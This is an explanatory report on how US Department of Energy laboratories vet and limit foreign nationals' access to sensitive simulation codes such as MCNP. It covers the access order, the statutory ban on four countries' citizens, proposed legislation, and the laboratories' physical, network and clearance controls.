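Once the laboratory learns of something that could change its assessment of a foreign national, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke his access. The order does not require a suspension in the meantime, so he could keep reading source code until the laboratory decides. If it suspends him, it has another 45 days to decide whether to restore his access. It must consult the Department's intelligence office before making a final decision. If the laboratory finds that he deliberately omitted information, it may revoke his access for that reason alone.

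When a foreign national leaves, the laboratory has 15 days to close the record in FACTS. It enters the actual start and end dates and the outcome, or notes that the person never came.

### Hosts and supervisors

Every foreign national has a host, an employee responsible for the activities that the access involves. Hosts must know enough about the work to understand what the foreign national is doing. They explain the conditions of access and report suspicious behaviour.

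Foreign nationals can be hosts if the Department or its contractor employs them. However, nationals of state sponsors of terrorism cannot host any other foreign national, and nationals of countries of risk cannot host anyone from a country on the sensitive list. A Chinese employee could therefore host a visitor from a country that is not on the list, but not one from Russia. Jefferson Lab went further, telling staff in its notice that people from either group could no longer host any foreign national.

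The order leaves each laboratory to set a "reasonable" number of people per host. Berkeley Lab's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025), written under the order's previous version, allows each host up to 30 affiliates (non-employees who work with the laboratory) or 20 visitors at a time. The limit for users of the laboratory's scientific instruments is ten per host. Hosts must be on site when their guests are, or name a substitute, and the access office checks the numbers every month.

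Nationals of any country on the sensitive list also need a waiver to directly supervise a contractor employee who has a security clearance. The head of the field office or the responsible headquarters office decides on the waiver after a counterintelligence risk assessment. The waiver lasts two years and does not let the supervisor see classified information, which the employee must still protect. The order does not explain the rule, but presumably the concern is that a manager who sets deadlines and writes appraisals can pressure an employee to talk about their work, even without any right to ask.

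At Los Alamos this could affect the hiring group, which advises colleagues on a classified weapons code. The Canadian could probably directly supervise someone with a clearance. Neither Chinese physicist could do so without a waiver, even though one is a permanent resident.

### Exemptions and user facilities

The order does not apply to US citizens with a second citizenship. It also exempts access to information that is public, or that the laboratory has documented as intended for publication, unless it concerns a sensitive subject. A foreign co-author can therefore exchange an openly publishable draft by email without a FACTS request, but needs one to discuss it at the laboratory.

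Other exemptions include public events, most deliveries, emergency crews and international nuclear inspections. Headquarters offices and the laboratory staff who support them can also exchange information remotely with foreign nationals if doing so directly supports work against nuclear proliferation. Foreign staff whom the laboratory has already approved may talk to colleagues at other sites without a new request if the conversation is unclassified and part of their assigned work. The more broadly the laboratory described the assignment, the more they can discuss.

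The Department applies lighter rules at many user facilities. Researchers using a facility outside the weapons complex under a standard user agreement do not need a Risk Matrix review, even if they are from a country of risk. Researchers from countries of risk must still wait for their indices check to be completed before they start, while those from "other designated countries" can start sooner. The order does not give a reason for the exemption, but an under secretary could hardly review every outside researcher's request individually. The exemption does not apply at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia.

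Critics in Congress worry about this gap, among others. In a letter, the Office of Senator Lee (2026) attributes to the Department a finding that thousands of users work remotely "with limited oversight", and asks what the Department is doing to reduce remote access by Chinese nationals.

### What has changed since 2004

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2004) set a 30-day lead time for cases that needed a completed indices check. A visitor from a sensitive country could often enter a property protection area before the check came back. The 2021 version included the Risk Matrix, and laboratories had to request an exemption before someone from a country of risk could work in a restricted area. *Limited Change to DOE O 142.3B, Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2022) replaced the exemption with the enhanced review and stated explicitly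 that remote access counts. Under that version, laboratories outside the NNSA could let most people from sensitive countries work on non-sensitive subjects once the laboratory had requested the check, but now the check usually has to be complete first. The weapons laboratories already had to wait for it, so the change mainly affects the science laboratories.

Some rules have loosened since 2004. Nationals of sensitive countries could not then host any foreign national at a site with classified work, but many now can. The 2004 order also required the approver to find that the benefits of each visit outweighed the risks. Its successor requires the laboratory to justify the access and to assess and reduce the risks, but only the enhanced review requires a written case that the access benefits the United States.

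In late 2017, the Department began exempting universities doing fundamental research if their foreign researchers did not enter Department facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *Background and Description of the Issue*. The Department withdrew the exemption in December 2019.

### The four physicists go through the review

The laboratory must apply the statutory ban on citizens of four countries before it starts this review, and anyone it admits under a waiver must still meet the order's other requirements. The four applicants in the table all want to work on the source code of MCNP. The table assumes that the ban stops none of them, that Canada is not on the sensitive list, and that the field office has delegated approval to the laboratory.

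| Physicist | Category | Form | Indices check before starting | Who approves | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, work visa | Non-sensitive country | CV | Yes, because MCNP is a sensitive subject | Laboratory | Two years |
| Chinese, work visa | Country of risk | Questionnaire | Yes | Laboratory, or an under secretary for a red area | Two years |
| Chinese, permanent resident | Country of risk | Questionnaire | Yes | Laboratory, or an under secretary for a red area | Two years |
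| US-Iranian dual citizen | Exempt | None | No | No approval needed | No limit |

Export law treats the two Chinese physicists very differently, but they get the same review for unclassified access. The second physicist's green card only makes it less likely that an expiring visa will cut the approval short. Permanent residency would matter more for an Iranian, because it would move the decision from the Secretary's level to the laboratory. It is strange that a green card makes approval easier for nationals of state sponsors of terrorism but not for Chinese nationals. The Department of Energy says only that it wants permanent residents to take part in its science "with an extra layer of review".

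Before the dual citizen became American, her Iranian birth and citizenship put her in the strictest category. Now the access order, like export law, does not apply to her. The Department explains that she has the same rights as any other US citizen. That is a good reason not to treat her as a foreigner, but the review depends on naturalisation to settle any doubts about her ties.

If the group wanted the Canadian only for its open code, he could get approval for up to four years without an indices check. The Chinese physicists would still need the check and have to renew their approval every two years. At Berkeley Lab, employees who do not pass these repeat reviews can lose their jobs as well as their access. Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to Los Alamos, because the Department applies different criteria at different sites.

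### What the review can miss

Much of the information comes from the applicants. A laboratory can check degrees and publications fairly easily, but a secret payment or a brother's job in a ministry is much harder to find. The indices check helps only if an agency already has information about the person, so someone a foreign intelligence service recruited last month could pass. The order does not require an interview with the applicant. The signed statement does not help the laboratory detect a lie, but prosecutors can use it if a lie is discovered later, which may deter some people.

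The questions also depend on the category. The Canadian does not fill in the long questionnaire, so the order does not require him to disclose money from a Chinese talent programme unless it amounts to employment. Laboratories have other rules on these programmes, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found that the Department did not follow them consistently.

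The volume of requests is another problem. The Department's sites dealt with about 55,000 foreign nationals in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019). That is roughly 70 requests per working day, even if each person made only one. Berkeley Lab requires a new request for every visit, even from people it has approved before, though one request can cover several days within two weeks. The same counterintelligence officers now have to finish more of their checks before people arrive. They can spend less time on each case or let the queue grow, and the 60-day waits suggest the queue is already long.

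After approval, the review relies heavily on hosts. They are required to understand the work, which makes sense because only a specialist would notice when a colleague's questions about reactor shielding begin to turn towards weapons. But the person who understands the work best is often the one who wanted the colleague there and will share credit for the results. A host who reports a suspicion could lose a collaborator and delay a project. A host with 30 affiliates also can't watch any of them closely.

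The DOE Office of Inspector General found in 2002 and 2008 that hosts did not always carry out protective measures. In the 2019 audit, it found continuing problems with managing foreign visits but no sign of unauthorised access at the sites it visited. Laboratories could reduce hosts' conflict of interest by choosing people who know the field but have no stake in the project. The order allows this but does not require it, and such people may be hard to find in a small specialty.

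## The ban on citizens of four countries at the weapons laboratories

A statute bars most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the weapons laboratories before they reach the access review. Congress passed the ban as section 3112 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law on defence policy, and it took effect on 15 April 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved it to section 6222 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

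### Who may not enter, and where

The Secretary of Energy and the head of the NNSA may not admit citizens or agents of the four countries, which the law calls "covered foreign nations", to the non-public areas of facilities that directly support the NNSA's mission. The ban covers such facilities at the weapons laboratories, at the factories that make nuclear weapons, and at sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The law does not define "agent", but the word presumably covers people of other nationalities who act for one of the four governments.

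Birthplace matters under the Department's access order but not under the statute, so the statute does not bar the Iranian-born Canadian. It also does not bar Cubans or Belarusians, although the order puts them in its strictest categories. Citizens of other countries on the Department's sensitive list need a completed background review before they enter. Congress wrote that agencies should finish these reviews within 15 days, a third of the time the Department recommends allowing.

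The ban leaves the Secretary free to admit:

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents
- people involved in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)
- people involved in exchanges about nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another binding agreement
- anyone at all, if the facility or part of it neither works directly on the NNSA's mission nor gets money to do so

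The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ban also keeps out nationals of the four countries who come as IAEA inspectors, but the text of the law allows the Secretary to admit them.

The exception for nonproliferation exchanges partly addresses an objection from the Biden White House. In June 2024, the White House opposed a House committee's version of the ban, which covered Chinese and Russian nationals (ExchangeMonitor, *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors*, 2024). Ambrose reported that year that the White House expected such a ban to severely limit nonproliferation contacts with experts from the two countries. The final law exempts these contacts only if a binding agreement provides for them, so an informal workshop at Los Alamos would still need a waiver for each Chinese or Russian guest.

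The last exception matters at facilities that do both weapons work and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility, a large laser at Livermore. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that Congress's explanatory statement allows the Department to partition such facilities when it decides which areas the ban covers.

### The waiver

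The Secretary, acting through the NNSA's Administrator, can waive the ban for an individual. At least 30 days before the person enters, the Secretary has to certify to Congress that:

- admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States
- the person will not learn any classified information or Restricted Data as a result
- the Department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks
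- the background review found no previously unreported affiliation with a covered foreign nation's military or intelligence organisations

Members of Congress can object to the waiver during the 30 days, but the Secretary can go ahead without their approval. The last condition covers only unreported affiliations. A physicist who had declared a past job at a Chinese military institute could meet it, though the Secretary might struggle to justify the first condition.

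No granted waiver is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the Department has never granted one, because the law requires the Department to send Congress a certification but not to notify the public.

### The stricter wording in the Department's order

Paragraph 4.n of Order 142.3C, the access order of March 2026, is meant to carry out the same ban, but its wording is stricter. The Department of Energy calls the prohibition "absolute" and applies it to any citizen or agent of the four countries, regardless of anything else in the order. The paragraph exempts public areas and allows waivers, but it does not mention permanent residents, inspectors or nonproliferation exchanges. It also covers every facility of a weapons laboratory, whether or not the facility supports the NNSA's mission. Read literally, it would exclude a Chinese citizen with a green card, and perhaps an American who also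 holds an Iranian passport.

The order's waiver provision mentions only the certification about national security and omits the statute's other three certifications and its 30-day requirement. An order cannot relax an act of Congress, so the Secretary would still have to meet all the statute's conditions.

The Department might be able to exclude permanent residents lawfully, because the statute preserves the Secretary's authority to admit them but does not give them a right to enter. But the order probably does not exclude them. The title of paragraph 4.n cites section 3112(c), which suggests that the paragraph loosely summarizes the statute. Other paragraphs still let laboratories approve permanent residents from state sponsors of terrorism, which include Iran. The part of the order written for contractors refers to paragraph 4.n without repeating it, and requires them to apply the statutory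 ban first, following the Department's guidance.

### How the laboratories apply the ban

Like the statute, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NDAA*, a notice to outside users of its neutron accelerator, exempts permanent residents from the ban. It also states that the ban does not affect US citizens with a second citizenship. From 15 April 2025, the laboratory withdrew access for all other citizens of the four countries, including those whose approvals ran past that date.

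The laboratory also cancelled their computer access. This goes beyond the wording of the statute, which mentions only admitting people to areas, but it makes sense for software, which a remote user can run or copy without entering the building. Researchers from the four countries can still be part of a team that proposes an experiment, as long as the team has other members. The other members must do everything that requires a badge or a login.

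That notice predates the order's "absolute" prohibition, but Los Alamos does not seem to have changed its practice since. A Los Alamos job advertisement on the recruitment site Monster around June 2026 still exempted green-card holders. It also listed Chinese citizens from Hong Kong and Macau as covered by the ban.

Permanent residents without a clearance still have to go through the access review, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncleared Foreign Nationals* confirms.

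### The four physicists under the ban

| Physicist | Does the statute bar entry? | Does paragraph 4.n, read literally? | What Los Alamos would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, work visa | No | No | Start the access review |
| Chinese, work visa | Yes, without a waiver | Yes, without a waiver | Reject the application |
| Chinese, permanent resident | No | Yes, without a waiver | Start the access review |
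| US-Iranian dual citizen | No | Unclear | Treat her as any other US citizen |

Export law and the access review might only have delayed the Chinese visa holder, but the ban will normally end his application to Los Alamos. The hiring group could ask for a waiver and truthfully argue that he would see no Restricted Data, because MCNP contains none and the group could keep him away from its work on the weapons code. It would be harder for the Secretary to explain why hiring him serves the national security interest, since the Canadian wrote a thesis on the same subject and can start without a letter to Congress.

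The ban applies to the weapons laboratories, not to the codes themselves, so he could still work with MCNP elsewhere. Oak Ridge, for example, could hire him if he passed the access review and the Department authorised his use of the code under Part 810.

The ban adds little direct protection for the codes, because the visa holder already lacked the clearance needed to use the weapons code, and MCNP already required an authorisation. But the ban keeps him away from the people who work on the codes, so he cannot overhear a conversation about the weapons code, find out which colleagues have clearances, or come across a file saved in the wrong folder. Controls on individual programs do little to reduce these risks.

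### The moratorium after the 1999 scandal

Congress had tried a temporary ban before, in 1999. The Washington Times recounts that in the late 1990s intelligence officials disclosed that China had obtained secrets about at least seven US warheads. Suspicion centred on Los Alamos. Congress responded with a moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries at the three weapons laboratories until the Department could certify that its safeguards were adequate.

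The older version of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, based its moratorium on the sensitive-countries list as it stood on 1 January 1999, so it covered more than the four countries that Congress chose in 2024. The moratorium is the closest precedent for the present ban, but reliable figures on how it affected research or recruitment are hard to find. Such figures could have shown whether scientists from other countries stayed away too.

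### Attempts to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories

In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a ban at every Energy Department laboratory. Its proposal added Cuba to the four countries, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress limited the final law to the NNSA's sites. Senator Mike Lee later blamed the Energy Committee's previous chairman for blocking the wider version. For the other laboratories, Congress instead required the Department to assess the counterintelligence risk from foreign visitors, which it now does through the access order.

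Senators Cotton and Lee and three Republican colleagues tried again in March 2025 with the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act; U.S. Senate, 2025). The table compares the bill with current law.

| | Section 6222, in force | GATE Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba |
| Sites | Facilities supporting the NNSA's mission at weapons laboratories, weapons factories and naval propulsion sites | All national laboratories |
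| Access | Entry to non-public areas | Premises, information and technology |
| Exceptions | US citizens, permanent residents, IAEA inspections, some nonproliferation exchanges | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Main test for a waiver | National security interest | Benefits outweigh the national security and economic risks |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver |

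The GATE Act would ban more people from more places, but its waiver would be quicker. The Secretary would have to consult the Department's intelligence director and a senior FBI counterintelligence official, and could then admit someone the same day. Congress would learn afterwards the person's country and the reasons for the waiver.

The bill contains no transition period, so on the day it became law, laboratories would have to cut off people they had already approved. It refers to "visitors" and "assignees" and never mentions employees, but it defines an assignee as anyone who has or is seeking approval for more than 30 consecutive days of access. That seems broad enough to include the roughly 2,100 Chinese nationals who are formally employed. Because the bill also covers information and technology, it might even stop a Chinese citizen at a foreign university from getting MCNP through Oak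 Ridge.

In January 2026, while the bill waited in committee, eleven Republican senators urged Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology. In a letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), they argued that Chinese scientists endangered the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses the national laboratories to speed up AI development. They did not say whether the ban should include permanent residents. The Washington Times (2026) understood it to include resident aliens, although the GATE Act exempts green card holders.

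The Department issued its new access order in March but kept individual review at the other laboratories. In June Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton complained that the Department had not substantially reduced Chinese access. They asked whether it would cap Chinese participation in unclassified research, and if not, why not. By then, according to Lee, Democrats on the Senate Energy Committee were blocking the GATE Act.

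The campaign also drew on a House investigation published in December 2025. According to The Tribune, investigators found more than 4,000 papers from US-funded research that had Chinese co-authors, and about 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the laboratories. The Washington Times described the investigation as showing that collaboration with the Department had helped China's nuclear weapons and other arms programmes. The number of papers alone does not establish that. A joint paper shows that people worked together, and anyone can read it once it is published. A ban on entering the laboratories would also not affect many of these collaborations, because a co-author in Beijing can contribute by email.

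Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a companion bill in the House in August 2026, as *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) first reported. The draft *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same terms as the Senate bill. Harrigan's office presented the waiver as a way to preserve access when counterintelligence professionals decide that it serves the national interest, but the Secretary would make that decision and would only have to consult them.

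Neither bill had become law by the end of August 2026. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), shows no cosponsors for the House version and no action after its introduction on 13 August.

### The case for a wider ban

Lee and Cotton's main argument is that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. A background check looks for past misconduct or existing ties, so it cannot rule out that officials will later put pressure on an honest physicist, perhaps through his parents. Senator James Risch made a similar point at the February 2025 hearing, where he accepted that a student might arrive with no bad intentions but said that the Communist Party debriefs students when they go home (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security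 Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

The January letter added two practical objections to vetting: there are more Chinese applicants than the Department's counterintelligence office can handle, and China hides scientists' links to the Communist Party. The 60-day waits at Berkeley Lab support the first objection, though they could also justify hiring more reviewers. Congress may have learned more from a two-year trial it ordered in 2018, in which the Department ran its own background reviews alongside those of the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. The Department had to report to the armed services and intelligence committees on how its reviews compared with the others in speed and effectiveness.

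Paul Dabbar, who ran the Department's science programmes in the first Trump administration, objected to how laboratories used their discretion. He told the hearing that he had required senior approval for contacts with China, but officials later delegated many decisions to the laboratories. He wanted to reverse the default, so that a laboratory would need a waiver to let someone in. He said the Department had once found people at one laboratory working for China, including on "joint nuclear weapons work". He gave no details in public, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the case was or whether a ban would have prevented it.

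Supporters also defend applying the ban to unclassified research that will appear in journals, which makes up most of the work. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the senators that papers leave out much of what makes research valuable. Someone who works in the laboratory also gets the data, learns how to make an experiment succeed and sees which approaches failed. That person can also learn more about simulation codes, and the corrections built into them, than someone who only reads the papers.

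### The case against a wider ban

Opponents of the ban argue first that the laboratories need talent from abroad. Geri Richmond, who held Dabbar's former responsibilities under President Biden, told the committee that 60 percent of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. Senator Martin Heinrich recalled that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bombs, had come from countries at war with the United States.

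These examples are weaker than they appear. The 60 percent includes people from every country, many of them now citizens, so it does not show how many scientists the laboratories would lose under a ban on five nationalities. Fermi and Bethe had moved to America to stay, and permanent residents are exempt from both the present ban and the GATE Act. The stronger concern is that a ban would keep the next generation of scientists from the five countries out of the laboratories while they are deciding where to settle. Many foreign scientists come on temporary visas and get green cards later.

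Richmond also objected that a general ban would restrict open science, meaning work that researchers intend to publish together. The science laboratories already have separate controls for classified material, export-controlled software and the subjects in the Risk Matrix. A ban there would therefore mostly remove people from work that the government has not chosen to protect. It could still prevent the loss of unpublished know-how that worries Puglisi, but it would do much more harm than a ban at Los Alamos, where open and secret work are closer together.

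Puglisi warned the committee against "closing our eyes or closing our doors", saying that either extreme would help China. She proposed a national centre to give institutions publicly available information about potential partners, and a faster process for collaborators who agree to clear rules in advance. Heinrich wanted the Department to brief senators on how it was carrying out the new law before they wrote another.

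The exemption for permanent residents is also hard to reconcile with the argument from Chinese law. If the intelligence law binds every Chinese citizen wherever they live, it binds a physicist with a green card as much as one on a work visa, and both may have parents in China. Supporters of the ban could reply that permanent residents have committed themselves to the United States and have more to lose. That is plausible, but it relies on judging a person's ties, which supporters say vetting cannot do reliably.

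Dabbar also suggested a less drastic change. An under secretary would have to approve every hire, visit and meeting involving a national of a country of risk, and could not delegate the decision. This would stop laboratories from approving their own guests, which he had complained about. But Chinese nationals alone made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal 2025, so considering each one separately would require seven or eight decisions every working day.

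## Badges, separate networks and clearances around the codes

Once a foreign national has approval under the access order, the laboratory still has to control which areas and files that person can reach, using security areas, badges, separate computer networks and file permissions. Classified codes also require a security clearance, which almost no foreign national can get.

### The security areas of a site

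Department of Energy sites have several kinds of security area, with stricter rules towards the middle. The Department's access order defines the two outermost. General access areas are open to the public. A foreign national can have lunch with a friend or go to a retirement party there without an access request, provided nobody shares the Department's information or technology. Property protection areas, where the Canadian could work on the open code, are the next areas in.

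In a 2002 order, now archived, the Department of Energy described its security areas as concentric, with the more sensitive areas inside the less sensitive ones. The more sensitive ones are limited, exclusion, protected, vital and material access areas. Classified work normally starts at the limited area. Simply being in an exclusion area would usually expose a person to classified information. The last three kinds mainly protect nuclear material and essential equipment, so they matter less for software.

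The Department of Energy's later order, *Physical Protection Program* (2021), requires sites to plan against a defined set of adversary capabilities. Golden (2023), in *Physical Protection (DOE O 473.1A)*, told the laboratories' contractors that for limited areas this means measures to deter, delay and detect anyone who enters without permission.

If the hiring group at Los Alamos moved its weekly meeting from a property protection area to a limited area, the Canadian would probably need a new approval to attend, even with the same agenda.

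### What a badge shows and when an escort is needed

Most federal employees carry an identity card that follows a government-wide standard. Foreign nationals instead get a local badge that is valid at only one site, according to the Department of Energy's *Foreign Interaction*, a set of procedures for its headquarters written under an older version of the access order.

Sandia National Laboratories issues the local badge only after checking the person's identity. Foreign nationals must wear it on the front of the body, above the waist, with the photograph facing out. Sandia's main site is on Kirtland Air Force Base, so they also need the Air Force's permission to enter the base. Depending on the foreign national's citizenship, the sponsor may have to bring them in and stay with them throughout.

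A badge can also be limited to particular buildings. Around 2009, foreign researchers at one of Livermore's laser facilities needed a badge showing they had access to that building, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Foreign National Investigators*. Colleagues could then see whether a visitor was allowed in before holding a door open for them.

Each site's security plan states when a foreign national needs an escort. At Department of Energy headquarters, foreign visitors need one in limited areas and in vault-type rooms, which are secure rooms for storing classified material. They also need one anywhere in the building during certain hours. The escort must be a US citizen with a permanent badge and stay for the whole visit. If staff leave a foreign delivery driver alone, the department's procedures require them to remove the driver and report a security incident.

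Other laboratories set their own rules. Jefferson Lab's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Plan* (2021) lets foreign nationals attend public events without approval but confines them to the general access area unless a trained host or escort goes with them. The lab also requires hosts to make sure that foreign nationals return their badges and that their computer accounts are closed when they leave.

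Escorts work well for a two-hour visit but not for a colleague who comes in every day for two years. A laboratory that employs the Canadian would do better to give him an office outside the limited areas and escort him only when he enters one. He would then spend most of his time near unclassified work, and the main question would be what he can access from his computer.

### Livermore's computing zones

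Livermore publishes an unusually detailed account of how it separates its supercomputers. Its supercomputing centre, Livermore Computing, divides its unclassified machines into a Collaboration Zone and a Restricted Zone. The classified machines are in the Secure Computing Facility and have no physical connection to the unclassified ones.

| | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone | Secure Computing Facility |
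|---|---|---|---|
| Export-controlled information | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sensitive unclassified information about nuclear facilities or naval reactors | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Classified information | Not allowed | Not allowed | Up to Secret Restricted Data |
| Connection | Mostly from the public internet | Laboratory's private network or an equivalent | Classified networks |
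| Main condition for an account | Laboratory approval | Special approval and a need for the work | Q clearance |

Livermore created the two unclassified zones so that more outside partners, including nationals of sensitive countries, could use its open supercomputers. Those machines had shared a network with the staff's office computers, which could open files on the supercomputers directly. Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 465*, an undated notice to users, announced that most of the supercomputers would move to the Collaboration Zone, where the outside partners could use them, and a few smaller ones to the Restricted Zone.

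Machines in the Collaboration Zone cannot connect to machines in the Restricted Zone or to the laboratory's internal office services, according to Livermore Computing's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*. Someone who steals a collaborator's password therefore cannot use it to reach the more sensitive machines. Users of the Restricted Zone log in with a separate token, a small device that generates one-time passwords.

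If the Canadian worked at Livermore, he would need an approved request in the laboratory's visitor-tracking system before he could get an account. Livermore Computing's *Policies and Procedures* also requires a computer security plan and a written explanation of why the programme needs him to have access. He would then complete a training course, request an account and request access to each machine separately. Nationals of sensitive countries may get fewer privileges. An older Livermore page says that these nationals did not routinely get access to the largest machines on the restricted network.

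Because of the statutory ban, this now applies to fewer people. If Livermore cancelled the computer accounts of the people it had to exclude, as Los Alamos did, its remaining sensitive-country users would be permanent residents and people from sensitive countries the ban doesn't cover.

### Where the zones overlap

Foreign nationals use the Collaboration Zone, which may also hold export-controlled information. A foreign researcher and a controlled code can therefore be on the same machine. The boundary between the zones doesn't separate them, so Livermore has to rely on each file's permissions.

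The zones also share some storage. When Livermore set them up, it gave each zone its own home directories for users' personal files. Large simulations produce too much data for these directories, so both zones could reach the same high-capacity disks. In *Bulletin 468*, Livermore Computing told users to move data between the zones by putting it on the shared disks and copying it from there. The boundary therefore depended partly on users knowing which files they could leave on a shared disk.

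Users of the Restricted Zone had to keep their executables off the shared disks. The bulletin does not give a reason, but the rule may have been meant to prevent tampering. Someone in the less protected zone could have replaced a program on a shared disk with an altered copy, which a user in the more protected zone would then have run with access to more sensitive files.

Los Alamos uses a different arrangement, which Mohd-Yusof (2011) described to visiting geoscientists in *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos*. A red network for classified work had no physical connection to any other network. Most unclassified work was on a yellow network behind a firewall, and foreign nationals needed specific approval to use it. A turquoise network was for work with outside partners, and the laboratory barred export-controlled source code and data from it. Los Alamos still divides its unclassified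 supercomputers between yellow and turquoise, according to Livermore Computing's instructions for connecting to them.

The turquoise rule protects controlled codes better than Livermore's Collaboration Zone does, because one wrong file permission on turquoise should not expose anything controlled. It is less convenient for mixed teams, though. At Los Alamos, the Canadian could use turquoise to work on the open code with outside partners, but he would have to switch to yellow, which requires extra approval, to work on MCNP.

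Foreign researchers are also cut off from much of the computing power. Mohd-Yusof put the capacity of Los Alamos's classified machines in 2011 at about 2.5 petaflops (2.5 million billion calculations per second), roughly eight times that of the unclassified machines.

Files can still enter a laboratory's classified machines from elsewhere. The weapons laboratories can send files to one another's classified machines over a network called SecureNet. Livermore also has a service for moving files from unclassified computers to one of its classified networks, according to Livermore Computing's *New Account Setup*. Scientists need such transfers because they write and test a lot of ordinary software on unclassified computers. Moving files in the other direction is far more dangerous. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied weapons codes from the laboratory's classified system to its unclassified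 one.

### Access groups for each code

On a shared machine, the operating system controls who can open which files. Most supercomputers use a version of Unix or Linux, where every file has an owner and belongs to a named group. The owner, the members of the group and everyone else each have separate permissions to read the file, change it or run it as a program.

A laboratory can set up two groups for one code. Developers can read and change the source code, while users can only run the executable. The laboratory can also withhold permission to read the executable, so that users can still run the program but have no simple way to copy it. An administrator can add someone to a group in seconds, so control over access depends on the approval required beforehand.

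New home directories at Livermore are open only to their owner, and Livermore Computing strongly recommends keeping them that way. But users who work with export-controlled files are responsible for protecting them. The centre checks random samples of unclassified files for misuse, which might catch a mistake, but only after others have had time to read the file. Its administrators may look at any program or data on the machines, so they need authorization to see the controlled codes.

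Some codes have restrictions based on the user's citizenship or employer:

- ALE3D, a Livermore code that simulates how solids and fluids deform and move, has been limited to US citizens since its creation, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Defense and Energy Department laboratories and their contractors can use it under individual agreements.
- ALEGRA is an unclassified, export-controlled code from Sandia. Sandia National Laboratories' *Licensing* limits it to US government agencies and companies that do defence work for them. The companies also need a certification on file with a government programme.
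- MCNP's source code requires a written justification, which RSICC asks applicants to submit with their request.

The rule for ALE3D is stricter than export law, which would let a permanent resident read the source code. The Chinese permanent resident could therefore get MCNP but not ALE3D. Livermore's public descriptions give no reason for requiring citizenship. Citizenship is simpler to check than a list of export destinations, but requiring it excludes people whom the law treats as US persons.

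Livermore made a separate version of ALE3D for industry that it can share more widely than the full code. US companies and academics can run it on the laboratory's supercomputers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *One of our most powerful codes is now available for industry use*. Someone has to decide which parts to leave out and keep both versions up to date, but the laboratory can share a useful tool without deciding for each new user how much of the full code they may see.

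Laboratories can also release executables without the source code, as with MCNP. Valentine told FedScoop that Oak Ridge keeps its cloud server for such executables on a separate network, firewalled from all the laboratory's other systems, because nationals of sensitive countries use the server.

File permissions do not prevent a skilled user from writing a similar program. Livermore prohibits users from re-creating software they are not authorised to have. The rule is hard to enforce against a physicist who already knows the equations, since a new transport code based on textbooks might look much like an old one. The corrections based on experiments are harder to reproduce.

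### The Q clearance

The Energy Department's Q clearance makes someone eligible for access to the most sensitive Restricted Data, while its L clearance covers less sensitive material. Livermore Computing requires a Q clearance for any account on the Secure Computing Facility, which includes El Capitan, the laboratory's flagship supercomputer.

Federal investigators check a clearance applicant's background, and officials then decide whether the person is eligible. A Q clearance requires US citizenship except in unusual cases, according to *Computing Systems Professional 1/2*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory job advertisement.

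Executive Order 12968, which set government-wide clearance rules in 1995, keeps such exceptions narrow. An agency may give a foreign employee limited access to classified information if the person has special expertise and there are compelling reasons. The access covers only a specific project, and only information that the government could release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. The Canadian's thesis on neutron transport would hardly qualify as special expertise, since the US-Iranian citizen wrote one too. Even if it did, the order would not allow access to weapon designs, because the United States does not give them to Canada.

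### Need-to-know and the Sigma categories

A clearance makes someone eligible for classified information but does not entitle them to all of it. The laboratories practise compartmentation by also requiring a work-related reason for access, which officials call need-to-know. For example, a Q-cleared chemist who studies ageing plastics has no more right to open a weapons design code than the Canadian does.

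Livermore applies this to computer accounts. Employees first request authorisation for classified computing in a category suited to their part of the organisation, then request an account on the secure machines. The laboratory reviews the authorisations every year. Employees must collect their first password in person, or receive it by US mail if they work elsewhere. At Los Alamos, the weapons programme paid for the classified machines and based access on its own needs, according to Mohd-Yusof.

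Weapon design information has its own additional categories, called Sigmas, which group it by subject. Sandia's visitor instructions list four that are in use:

- Sigma 14 covers ways to defeat the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon.
- Sigma 15 covers how those devices are designed and how they work.
- Sigma 18 covers design information that would help another country build a weapon based on a proven US design.
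- Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices, such as terrorists might try to build.

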